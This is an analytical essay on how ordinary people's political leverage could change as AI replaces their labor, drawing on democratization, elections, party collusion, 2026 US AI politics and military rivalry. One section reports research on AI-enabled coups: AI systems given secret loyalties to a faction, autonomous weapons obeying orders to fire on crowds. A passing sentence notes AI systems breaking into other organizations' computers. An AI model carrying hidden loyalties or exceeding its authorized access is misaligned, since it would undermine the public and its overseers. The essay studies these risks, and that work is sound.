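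Spaniards gained free elections, legal parties and unions, and, in 1978, a democratic constitution. Public spending rose from about a quarter of GDP in the mid-1970s to about two fifths a decade later, partly because of pensions and unemployment benefits. Unemployment passed 20 percent over the same period, so the new democracy spent more on people without work, although most of the labor force still had jobs and paid taxes. Officials who had served the old regime also benefited from the change. Przeworski observed in an early paper, *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, that Spain became a democracy without purging even the political police.

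Suárez needed Spaniards to vote and show restraint, and people without jobs could have done both. But the strikes that had weakened the old system depended on workers.

### How often a split leads to democracy

Insiders remove most of the dictators who fall. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik studied 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 left under public pressure to democratize.

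When an autocracy changes leaders, the public often gets only a new dictator. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz found in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014) that only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies between 1946 and 2010 also ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy, an outcome that Brooker's *Non-Democratic Regimes* also describes as common. Fewer than one in four leadership changes therefore led to democracy. Splits themselves are harder to count, because a faction that loses quietly may leave no record.

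Where democracy did follow, ordinary people had often been protesting. Treisman cites work by Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman on 78 transitions between 1980 and 2008, about half of which took place amid conflict over the distribution of wealth and income. This only partly supports Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites give people the vote to avert revolution. Haggard and Kaufman did not test whether elites democratized to make a lasting promise of redistribution.

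Treisman examined 316 episodes between 1800 and 2015. He judged whether each fit any of several theories in which rulers choose democracy, for instance to win support against a rival or to end a deadlock. Between 22 and 39 percent probably fit at least one. Only 1 or 2 percent fit Lizzeri and Persico's theory, in which elites want better public goods. Rulers' mistakes probably contributed to between 67 and 85 percent. Augusto Pinochet of Chile, for example, called a referendum in 1988 expecting to win, but lost. Argentina's Leopoldo Galtieri lost power after starting a war over the Falkland Islands.

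These percentages depend on Treisman's own reading of each case. He also studied only cases in which democracy emerged, so his results cannot show how much a mistake improves the chances of democracy, since dictators who stay in power surely make mistakes too. An opening can also fail without having been a mistake. Slantchev and Matush (2019), in *The Authoritarian Wager*, show that a ruler with a moderate capacity for repression may sensibly gamble on allowing open opposition. In their model, rulers who can repress opposition completely do so.

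Newly rich groups can also split from an older elite. Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that rising business classes wanted representative government because they feared that a state run by the old elite would seize their property. They found that democratization was more likely where incomes were unequal, which they took as a sign of a growing business class, and less likely where land ownership was unequal. Owners of AI companies might want similar protection from a government that could confiscate their systems. But a parliament that represented only property owners could provide that protection, and nineteenth-century business owners were often willing to leave workers out.

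### Crowds, soldiers and officials

Przeworski's early paper helps explain why a faction inside the regime would want mass protests. Suppose a move against the ruler succeeds only if 20 of his 50 top officials join it. An official who joins with only five others may go to prison, while one who stays loyal when 20 others rebel ends up on the losing side. Each official therefore looks for signs of what the rest will do, such as the leader's illness, an economic crisis or mass unrest. A large protest can persuade officials to desert even if the protesters could never overthrow the ruler by force.

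Crowds can also make soldiers hesitate. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, opposed them from its parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered outside. Elite units did not carry out the planned assault, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Officials can help a faction by revealing what the ruler wants to hide. On the night of Chile's 1988 referendum, before the government conceded, the air force commander Fernando Matthei told reporters that Pinochet had lost. This made it much harder for Pinochet to deny the result.

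People without jobs can join mass protests just as workers can, but they cannot stop production by going on strike. Soldiers and officials, by contrast, have influence only while the ruler needs their work.

Crowds are also easier to prevent than they look, because a government with good surveillance may need to deter only a few people. Hermansson explains the growing demonstrations in Leipzig in 1989 with the sociologist Mark Granovetter's idea that people join a protest once enough others have joined. In a group of 100 people, suppose the first will protest alone, the second will join one protester, the third will join two, and so on, so that all 100 end up protesting. If surveillance frightens the second person into waiting for two others, the first protests alone and the other 99 stay home.

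### If AI systems replace the accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization, argue that AI could let a small group seize power without much human help. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone who helped build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

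Hadshar said in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that anyone launching a coup today needs many willing people, which limits how extreme the plan can be. She expects AI to remove that limit. If AI systems did the work of 45 of the 50 officials in the earlier example, a plotter who controlled those systems would have at most five people to win over, and would hardly need a crowd to persuade them. Coups could then become easier and bring the public fewer benefits.

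A faction without such systems would still want allies, but ordinary people would have less to offer it. The crowd in Moscow could protect Yeltsin because the men outside were reluctant to kill civilians, but autonomous weapons might fire on a crowd if ordered to.

Designers could build some of that reluctance into AI systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, and that outside experts check them for secret loyalties. A military system that refused an illegal order would do what a disobedient soldier does now, without a crowd having to persuade it. But anyone able to retrain the system could remove the refusal.

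Hadshar also thinks the checks could remove a safeguard against the government. A company might secretly design its systems to stop working if a government used them to seize power, and an inspection could uncover this. She would like several branches of government to have access to the best AI systems, so that no branch can dominate the others.

Nearly everyone, including much of today's elite, would lose if a handful of people took control. Hadshar accepts this but doubts that the losers would manage to act together in time. She thinks AI could help large numbers of people coordinate, making them more powerful than they are now. It is hard to predict whether AI would help them more than it helped the police, and the answer could differ between countries.

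AI would also change both the risk and the value of a limited opening in Przeworski's game. If repression almost always worked, people would not dare to organize, so softliners could open the regime safely. But a limited opening was worth 10 to them only because they wanted broader popular support, and rulers whose machines did the work and the policing would need that support less. If an opening were worth less than 7 to them, they would keep the regime closed even if opening it were safe.

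## What voters gain from close elections

In a democracy, politicians need ordinary people's votes every few years, so people have influence even when the regime is not split. How much politicians do for voters in return depends on how close the election is, what voters know, and what politicians lose if they are defeated.

### How a vote turns into a clinic

Suppose a mayor running for reelection expects any result from a 100-vote loss to a 100-vote win, all equally likely. Building a clinic would add 40 votes to her margin. This would turn any loss by fewer than 40 votes into a win, raising her chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. If she expected to win by 300 to 500 votes, the clinic would not improve her chance of winning, although it would be worth just as much to its patients.

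Voters also have to know that the mayor built the clinic. If only half of the people who would reward her found out, the clinic would add 20 votes and raise her chance of winning by 10 percentage points. She also has to mind losing, because if her party would find her an equally good job after a defeat, she has little reason to build anything.

The size of the winning coalition determines how many supporters a leader needs, but leaders work harder to win a few more when the race is close. Parties therefore court marginal voters, who might switch sides or not vote at all. Scholars disagree about whether a party does better by rewarding loyal supporters or undecided voters, but neither strategy requires voters to have jobs. Cascio and Washington (2012) point out in *Valuing the Vote* that both strategies favor people who can vote over people who cannot.

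### Brazil's voting machines

Until the mid-1990s, Brazilians voted by writing a candidate's name or five-digit number on a paper ballot. Yet 23 percent of adults could not read or write a simple note, and a quarter or more of the votes were blank or invalid. In 1998, voters in São Paulo had to choose among 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. New electronic machines had a keypad like a telephone's and displayed the chosen candidate's photograph.

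In 1998, the manufacturer could not make enough electronic voting machines for all of Brazil, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used them. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara 2015) compares municipalities just above and just below that cutoff. About 78 percent of votes were valid with paper ballots and about 90 percent with machines, while turnout was the same. The share of valid votes rose by roughly 15 percentage points where illiteracy was high and 9 where it was low, so the machines mainly helped people with little schooling.

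Brazilian states with many large towns got most of their voting machines in 1998, and the others caught up in 2002. Health spending grew faster in the first group after 1998 and in the second after 2002. Fujiwara estimates that counting the votes of about another tenth of the electorate raised state health spending by 34 percent over eight years. Poorer Brazilians depended on public clinics, while many richer ones had private care. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share with at least seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of babies with low birth weight fell by 0.5 points. Neither share changed among better-educated mothers.

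State legislators could respond quickly by amending the budget to send a doctor and other health workers to a particular community. In 2002, São Paulo's 94 legislators proposed 107 amendments that mentioned this program.

These Brazilians got more health care because the machines made more of their votes count, without changing the value of anyone's work. Cleaner elections may explain part of the effect, since *Free or fair elections?*, another study of the machines, found that they prevented people from adding false votes during the count. Fujiwara, however, found little evidence of fraud. Most of the new voters already had leverage through their labor, so his results cannot show how much a vote would be worth without it.

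### New voters in the United States

American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, Miller (2008) looked for sudden changes after each state's law. Legislators immediately began voting differently, and local spending on public health jumped. The money paid for campaigns that taught hygiene door to door, and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. The decline was limited to deaths from infections that hygiene can prevent, so general prosperity is unlikely to explain it.

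The effect on politicians may not have lasted. Moehling and Thomasson (2012), in *The Political Economy of Saving Mothers and Babies*, studied a program that gave states federal money for mothers' health education between 1922 and 1929. The timing of women's suffrage affected how states took part, but this influence soon faded and had no effect on health spending after the program ended. Historians often explain this by saying that politicians had expected women to vote as a bloc and relaxed when they did not. Some children still benefited for life, as Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018) found that those from poor families who grew up after women gained the vote got considerably more schooling.

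Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965 with some concern for America's image in the Cold War. The act banned the literacy tests that southern officials had used to stop Black people from registering to vote. Cascio and Washington compared counties in the seven southern states that had used these tests with counties in the four that had not. For every additional 10 percentage points of Black residents, a county's state funding per person rose by an extra 5 percent over the next decade and a half. In the average county, the extra rise was 12.4 percent. Nearly three quarters of state funding to counties went to education.

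Cascio and Washington acknowledge that county figures cannot prove that the money reached Black residents, but more Black teenagers enrolled in school in the same places. Few state officials were Black in these years, so most of the politicians who moved the money were white. George Wallace of Alabama, who had promised "segregation forever" when he became governor in 1963, said in his 1971 inaugural speech that the state belonged to Black and white people alike.

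State money moved toward Black communities just as southern farms stopped needing their labor. Machines picked about half of American cotton in 1960 and nearly all of it by 1970. White landowners had depended on Black workers for generations and had still left them with poor schools. The vote brought Black southerners state money that decades of field work had not. Many of them had other jobs by then, however, so the timing doesn't isolate the effect of the vote.

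### Newspapers and one-party states

These American studies measure what people gained from getting the vote rather than from close elections. Before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the Democrats had a near monopoly on power in the South. In *Political Competition and Economic Performance* (2005), Besley, Persson and Sturm estimated that the competition that followed the Act raised long-run income per person by about 20 percent in the average affected state. In *Political competition, policy and growth* (2010), they found that states with weak competition had higher taxes, less capital spending and slower income growth, and were less likely to have right-to-work laws, which let employees refuse to pay union fees.

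People whose labor is no longer needed might gain little from this kind of competition. Growth reaches most voters through their wages, so parties can win votes by promising it. If the income from growth went to the owners of machines, other voters would benefit only if a government taxed it and shared the proceeds.

Evidence from India suggests that governments respond more when voters are better informed. Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, found that state governments responded to poor harvests and floods with more food distribution and relief spending where people bought more newspapers and where politicians were more accountable to voters. In a state with median newspaper circulation, a 10 percent fall in food production was associated with a 1 percent rise in public food distribution. In a state with higher circulation than three quarters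 of states, the rise was about 2.3 percent.

States with many newspaper readers may differ in other ways that help explain this. Still, the people who needed relief often included farm laborers who had no work because the crop was lost. For a few months, these laborers were in much the same position as citizens whose labor is no longer needed, although they would be needed again at the next harvest. A government that controlled the AI systems people got their news from could make relief less likely by hiding its failures, even if everyone could still vote.

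### Why governments protect pensions

Retired people are the closest example of citizens who can vote but don't work, and governments are careful not to anger them. In May 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration proposed deep cuts to Social Security, the American public pension, for people who retired early. Eight days later the Senate, which his own party controlled, rejected the idea by 96 votes to 0.

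Britain's government promised in 2010 to raise the state pension each year by the highest of price inflation, earnings growth and 2.5 percent. It then froze most benefits for people of working age from 2016 to 2020. Many of the families that lost money had someone in work, so the government was not favoring people for their current work. One explanation is that older people were more likely to vote. The polling company Ipsos MORI estimated that 78 percent of people aged 65 and over voted in 2015, against 43 percent of those aged 18 to 24.

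Past contributions also give citizens a claim to support. Franklin Roosevelt said he had financed Social Security with payroll taxes so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program." Early retirees had a weak claim based on what they had paid in. Ida May Fuller, who received the first monthly check, had paid $24.75 and collected almost $22,900. But workers who see a deduction on every payslip believe they have earned a pension, and politicians know this.

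New Zealand pays a public pension to older residents whether or not they ever worked. When its government announced a strict income test in 1991, public anger forced it to retreat. A pension can therefore be politically safe even if recipients don't need a record of contributions, although most of New Zealand's pensioners had worked and paid income tax.

Comparisons between countries give conflicting evidence about how much votes influence benefits. The economists Friedrich Breyer and Ben Craig found that rich democracies had larger pension programs where the median voter was older. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that democracies spent no more on pensions than dictatorships with similar incomes and populations, which suggests that votes are not the main cause of pension spending. Assaf Razin, Efraim Sadka and Phillip Swagel found that benefits per person tended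 to be lower where each worker had more dependents to support. If taxes on machines paid for the benefits, workers would have less reason to resist the benefits.

Younger people also support pensions, because they expect to grow old and would rather not support their parents alone. Workers might vote to help people whom machines had replaced if they feared losing their own jobs next, but would have less reason to if they felt safe. In Dutch surveys, the sociologist Wim van Oorschot found that people considered the old more deserving than the unemployed. Respondents cared about whether someone was to blame for their need and whether they had contributed in the past. Nobody could reasonably blame people for losing their work to machines, but a generation that had never worked would have no past contributions to point to.

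### Adults without work vote less

In recent presidential elections, turnout among unemployed Americans was roughly ten percentage points lower than among those with jobs. Even a moderate gap in turnout can substantially reduce a group's power. Suppose that 70 percent of workers vote but only 50 percent of idle people do. If 30 percent of adults are idle, they cast 23 percent of the votes. They would not be a majority of voters until about 58 percent of adults were idle.

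People whose labor is no longer needed may be in most danger while they are still a large minority, because parties could win without them and workers might resent paying to support them. Once most adults had lost their jobs, any party that ignored them would have trouble winning a fair election.

Low turnout is not inevitable. The political scientist Andrea Campbell found that Social Security helped turn older Americans into active voters. It gave them time, money and a common interest, and poorer retirees, who depended on it most, were especially likely to defend it. Another political scientist, Joe Soss, interviewed recipients of welfare for poor families and recipients of disability insurance. Welfare recipients dealt with caseworkers who had a lot of power over them, and many concluded that complaining to any part of government was useless. Disability recipients dealt with an agency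 that followed more predictable rules, and they were less discouraged. Idle people might therefore be more willing to vote and complain if they had a regular income that officials could not easily withhold than if their income depended on a caseworker's approval.

### Do governments listen mainly to the rich?

People who vote may still have little influence over policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes in American policy between 1981 and 2002 with surveys of what people at different incomes wanted. The government adopted about 45 percent of the changes that four fifths of affluent people (those at the 90th percentile of income) supported, and about 18 percent of the changes that only a fifth of them supported. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference.

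Omar Bashir argued that Gilens and Page's method could easily miss the middle's influence because affluent and middle-income people agreed so often. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups took the same side on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Gilens and Page replied that people who get what they want only when the rich also want it have little power of their own.

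The critics are right that the study does not prove that the rich rule America, but their own figures are discouraging for anyone without an income. Proposals that only the poor supported passed about 19 percent of the time, roughly half as often as those that only the middle class or only the affluent supported.

Affluent and middle-income voters might also stop agreeing on taxes. Most people in both groups currently live on wages, and neither group wants wages taxed heavily. If most income came from AI systems, the owners of those systems would want low taxes on that income and nearly everyone else would want high ones. Elections would then have to settle a conflict that has been much less common in the American data.

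### Sharing AI wealth at home and abroad

The columnist Matthew Yglesias expects voters in rich democracies to win that conflict. In *We may miss the sweatshops* (The Argument, 2026), he says the welfare state is now limited by worries that money is scarce and that taxes and benefits may discourage work. Automation would ease both worries, because machines would produce more and human work would matter less. If American democracy survives, he argues, competition for votes will give politicians strong reasons to share the wealth broadly.

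The evidence from Brazil and the American South partly supports him, since politicians there spent more on people once their votes began to count. But those people gained clinics and schools, which cost far less than a permanent income for most of the population would. Owners of AI systems would also have more to lose than Brazilian taxpayers did, and more money to spend opposing such an income.

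Yglesias is much less hopeful about people in poor countries. After Britain, nearly every country that became rich started by selling clothes or other simple goods made by cheap labor. If robots could make socks more cheaply, buyers would have no reason to order them from poor countries. He also sees little precedent for large and lasting payments from rich countries to poor ones. In 1970 the United Nations set a target for rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income in aid, and on average they have given about half that or less. By comparison, the United States spends about 5 percent of its national income on Social Security alone.

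American retirees can vote out a senator who cuts their pensions. A garment worker in Bangladesh who lost her job to an American company's robots could vote only in Bangladesh, whose government might have no way to tax that company.

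## When parties and elites agree not to compete

Competing for voters takes money and effort. Two parties that would otherwise outbid each other with clinics and pensions may both do better by agreeing to take turns in office. Economists call this collusion and have studied it mostly among companies that agree to keep prices high.

### Why rivals keep a bargain

Suppose holding office is worth 10 per term in salaries, contracts and jobs for supporters. Two parties agree to share this, so each gets 5 per term on average. Either party could break the agreement by surprising voters with a slightly better offer, and would then win alone and keep nearly all of the 10. After that, the parties would compete openly, spending 6 of every 10 on voters and keeping 2 each.

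A party that breaks the agreement gains about 5 now and loses 3 in every later term. If it values each term at a fraction d of the term before, its future losses add up to 3d/(1 − d), which is more than 5 when d is above 0.625. A party with a d of 0.9 would lose 27 to gain 5, so it keeps the agreement, while a party with a d of 0.5 would lose only 3, so it breaks the agreement.

Collusion is harder with more parties. If ten parties shared office, each would get 1 per term. A party that broke the agreement and won alone would gain an extra 9 for one term, but the open competition that followed would leave each party with 0.4, so it would lose only 0.6 in each later term. The agreement would hold only if each party valued the next term at least about 94 percent as much as this one.

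Newcomers also weaken the bargain. If an outsider had a one in three chance each term of permanently replacing both parties, the next term would be worth only 60 percent as much to them as the current one, rather than 90 percent, and they would stop cooperating. Colluding parties therefore have reason to write election rules that keep outsiders off the ballot.

An agreement not to compete also requires spoils that the parties can share. They can divide jobs and contracts, and take turns holding a presidency. But a faction that expected one term in office to give it lasting control of the most capable AI systems would break the agreement, because it would have no later punishment to fear. Ordinary people might gain nothing when the agreement broke down, because the faction would not have to worry about later elections either.

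In this example, voters lose 6 per term from collusion, whether or not they have jobs. Being able to vote does little to protect people without work if nobody competes for their votes.

### Cartel parties

The political scientists Richard Katz and Peter Mair argued in 1995 that the main parties in many Western democracies had begun to collude. Older mass parties had relied on their members' dues and unpaid work. As membership fell, governments began to fund parties from taxes, starting in West Germany in 1959. Katz and Mair thought the established parties used their control of the state to write funding and broadcasting rules that suited them all. Losing an election then mattered less, because the losers kept their subsidies and staff. The parties' policies also converged, so voters mainly chose which team of managers would govern.

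A party that lives on subsidies is a little like a ruler who lives on oil, because both can manage without ordinary people's money and work. The party still needs their votes, and most critics of the theory start from this point. Herbert Kitschelt argued that any one party could win votes by breaking with the others, so the cartel should be unstable. Parties might have similar policies simply because they face the same tight budgets. Ruud Koole objected that close ties between parties and the state do not prove that the parties collude. Susan Scarrow found little sign that subsidies had kept out new parties, and small parties often receive subsidies too.

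Italy offers evidence for both sides. In a 1993 referendum, about 90 percent of voters chose to end state funding of parties, but parliament soon restored much of it as generous "reimbursements" for election expenses. The Five Star Movement, which the comedian Beppe Grillo co-founded in 2009, attacked the whole political class and won about a quarter of the vote in 2013 and a third in 2018. In 2019 its coalition government introduced a "citizens' income" for poor households, including many in which nobody worked.

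Katz and Mair had expected challengers to exploit resentment of the cartel in this way, so Five Star's success is consistent with their argument. It also suggests that such cartels do not always keep challengers out, and that people without jobs can benefit when a challenger gets in. But Giorgia Meloni, who had campaigned against the citizens' income, became prime minister in 2022, and her government replaced it with narrower benefits that excluded many adults it considered able to work.

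### Spain's arranged elections

For much of the nineteenth century, Spanish parties that could not win power by other means asked generals to seize it for them. Under the constitution of 1876, Antonio Cánovas's Conservatives and Práxedes Sagasta's Liberals took turns governing instead. When the governing party became too weak to continue, the monarch appointed the other, which then held an election. Its interior minister bargained over who should win each seat, leaving a respectable number for the opposition. Local bosses known as caciques secured the agreed results with favors, threats and false counts.

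In 1890 Spain's Liberals gave the vote to all men over 25, and the electorate grew from under a million to almost five million. Ministers kept arranging election results much as before. A law of 1907 let unopposed candidates take their seats without a vote, and more than a third of deputies did so in 1923.

The poor got little from these governments. Taxes on food and other everyday goods took a large share of their income, and until 1912 richer families could pay to keep their sons out of the army. More than half of Spaniards could not read in 1900. From that year, parliament did require employers to compensate injured workers. But workers won the eight-hour day in 1919 through a strike that began at Barcelona's main electricity company and shut down much of the city's industry.

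The bargain weakened as the number of parties and factions grew. An anarchist killed Cánovas in 1897, Sagasta died in 1903, and their parties split into quarreling factions. Republicans, Socialists and Catalan regionalists won seats in the cities, where caciques had less control. In 1923 General Miguel Primo de Rivera seized power with the king's consent. The historian Raymond Carr thought parliament was becoming more genuine when the coup ended it. The collusion therefore gave way to dictatorship before open competition could develop.

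### Colombia's National Front

Leaders of Colombia's Liberal and Conservative parties agreed to share power to end fighting between their supporters, which killed roughly 200,000 people from the late 1940s onward. The agreement was also a negotiated exit from the dictatorship of General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla, who had taken power in 1953. Rojas fell in May 1957, and voters approved the power-sharing arrangement, known as the National Front, that December.

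From 1958 to 1974 Colombia's two main parties alternated in the presidency every four years. For most of that time they split the seats in Congress equally, whatever the vote, and no other party could legally hold any. A bargain with a known final term should unravel, because neither party has anything to lose by cheating in that term, which gives both less reason to keep the bargain in the term before. Colombia's lasted partly because it was written into the constitution.

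The Front greatly reduced killing between the two parties' supporters, which mattered a great deal to the rural poor, who had suffered most of the deaths. The 1957 referendum also reserved at least a tenth of the national budget for education, and school enrollment grew quickly. Land reform was less successful. A 1961 law created an agency to redistribute land, but the agency moved slowly. President Carlos Lleras Restrepo helped peasants organize to push for more, and in 1971 they occupied hundreds of estates. In January 1972, politicians from both parties met landowners at Chicoral and agreed to protect most large farms. The peasants could not turn to a rival party, because both parties had made the agreement.

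Turnout in Colombia's congressional elections fell from 69 percent in 1958 to 37 percent in 1964. Rojas then returned as a challenger and got around the ban on other parties by running his candidates as Liberals or Conservatives. He promised the urban poor cheaper food and free services, and by the official count he lost the 1970 presidential election by about 64,000 votes out of four million. Many of his supporters believed the government had stolen the election, and some later helped found the M-19 guerrillas. The two parties stopped alternating the presidency on schedule in 1974 but kept sharing cabinet posts until 1986.

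### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Before the 2026 midterm elections, donors from the American AI industry were paying for rival campaigns, although the industry might seem well suited to collusion because it has few leading companies and they deal with one another constantly. The donors gave to networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

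Leading the Future, an AI super PAC network launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

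Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Voters elected 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed and at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its record is less impressive than it looks. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

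The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety.

In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Voters also sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day, and Democrats took both houses of Congress (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). AI was only part of the reason.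 *Big Tech goes down with GOP* (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues) cites a Republican consultant who said the Iran war and its effects at home were among voters' main concerns.

These results partly support the idea that a divided elite will court ordinary people. NDTV Profit reports that Public First helped elect Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who had written major AI laws in Colorado and California. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, yet he endorsed state regulations that its funders opposed. Politicians seem to have feared voters more than the industry's money.

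But the two networks disagreed mainly about regulation, and neither made sharing the income from AI its main cause. Giving to both parties also buys access to whoever wins, which is especially useful for blocking laws. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future noted that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate.

Brockman canceled a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected. Those employees might have less leverage if AI took over more of the company's research.

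### The White House accord

On September 29, five weeks before the election, Brockman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, although they had funded opposing networks. Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for controls on the most advanced AI models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of each company's board to oversee them all. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

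The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding," while Amodei said it was only "a start." The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on December 3 to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for board reviews by January 31, 2027.

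The accord could be a response to public alarm, since it followed a series of incidents in which AI systems broke into other organizations' computers. It could also be an attempt by large companies to set their own rules so that Congress would not. Amodei's separate proposal that AI companies should slow down together, published on September 12, has raised similar suspicions. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the regulation he wants would protect established companies, because new ones could least afford to comply.

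Four subscribers to AI services have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which made their subscriptions less valuable (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Amodei had acknowledged the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

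An agreement not to compete can help the public, as when governments agree on a minimum tax on companies. If racing makes each AI company take risks that none would take alone, an agreement to slow down could protect people who aren't their customers. Meetings to arrange this could also help the companies agree on prices or on how to oppose new taxes, so it matters who else attends.

The accord looks too weak to sustain a cartel. A bargain lasts if the parties can detect and punish cheating, but here each company hires its own auditor and faces no stated penalty. These gaps also make it a weak safety agreement. The accord also did not stop politicians from competing over AI, since Democrats won seats by campaigning against the industry weeks after its leaders had signed. The companies could not reserve the seats in Congress for themselves, as Colombia's parties did.

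## Military and economic rivalry between states

Colombia's parties could write their bargain into a constitution, but states have no government above them to enforce an agreement. A state that stops competing therefore risks being invaded, facing threats it cannot resist, or having to copy its rivals later on worse terms.

In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry brought American steam warships into Tokyo Bay. Japan's rulers had tightly restricted foreign contact for two centuries and had no ships to match his, so they signed a treaty the next year. Rebels overthrew them in 1868, and the new government copied Western factories, armies and schools. By official figures, primary school enrollment rose from 28 percent of children in 1873 to more than 90 percent three decades later. The government also introduced conscription, and some peasants rioted against it.

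Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that technology only opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through." If one group gains an advantage from a new technology, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group. This competition favors whatever makes a state strong, so citizens benefit only where that strength depends on their health, schooling or loyalty.

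### Which societies survive

Dafoe developed the argument with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel in *Anarchy as Architect*, published in International Studies Quarterly (2024). "Anarchy" here means the lack of a world government. At any time, the available technology makes many kinds of society feasible, and these differ in their people's welfare and in their ability to compete. Only those above a minimum level of competitiveness can last. A new technology makes more kinds of society feasible, but it can also raise that minimum.

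Suppose, for illustration, that a society survives if it is at least 80 percent as strong as the strongest one.

| Society | Welfare | Strength | Survives before AI | Survives after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers without an army | 9 | 4 | No | No |
| Educated democracy | 8 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Conscript dictatorship | 4 | 9 | Yes | No |
| Automated, income shared | 12 | 14 | Not yet feasible | No |
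| Automated, citizens neglected | 2 | 20 | Not yet feasible | Yes |

Before AI, a society needs a strength of at least 8 to survive, and the best surviving society has a welfare of 8. AI makes a welfare of 12 feasible but raises the minimum strength to 16, so only the society that neglects its citizens survives. If neglecting citizens gave a strength of 17 instead of 20, the minimum would be 13.6. The automated society that shared its income would then survive, and people could be better off than before. The outcome depends on how much strength a state loses by looking after people whose labor it does not need.

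In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine retell two of the paper's ancient examples. Bronze weapons were very effective but bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield and held power. Once smiths could work iron, states could arm a large part of the population. Infantry replaced the chariot elite, power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell.

Broadstreet's *Blood and Iron* adds that iron let smaller states field competitive armies. In Greece, the number of states grew at least fifty-fold, from a few Bronze Age kingdoms to hundreds of city-states. But historians still dispute why several Bronze Age kingdoms had collapsed, and the huge Assyrian empire later armed itself with iron, so cheap weapons did not always spread power.

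Farming is a technology that probably made life worse for a long time. Dafoe thinks the typical person's health and welfare declined between the rise of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. But farmers could feed more people on the same land, so they could outnumber foragers who ate better.

### What governments gave to people they needed as soldiers

The average army of a western European great power doubled between the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and had tripled again by the nineteenth, according to figures that Rouanet and Piano cite. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage used data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and found strong evidence that railways increased the number of men states mobilized. They found little sign that the French Revolution was a turning point, although a common explanation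 for the growth of armies is that the revolution gave ordinary men a nation to fight for.

An army without railways had to carry its food on carts or take it from nearby farms, so beyond a certain size, adding soldiers mostly made the army hungrier. With railways, a state could move and supply far more men. In 1870 Prussia and its allies brought about 460,000 soldiers to the French border in less than three weeks. In the late twentieth century, missiles and other precision weapons made very large armies less useful, and the great powers reduced theirs.

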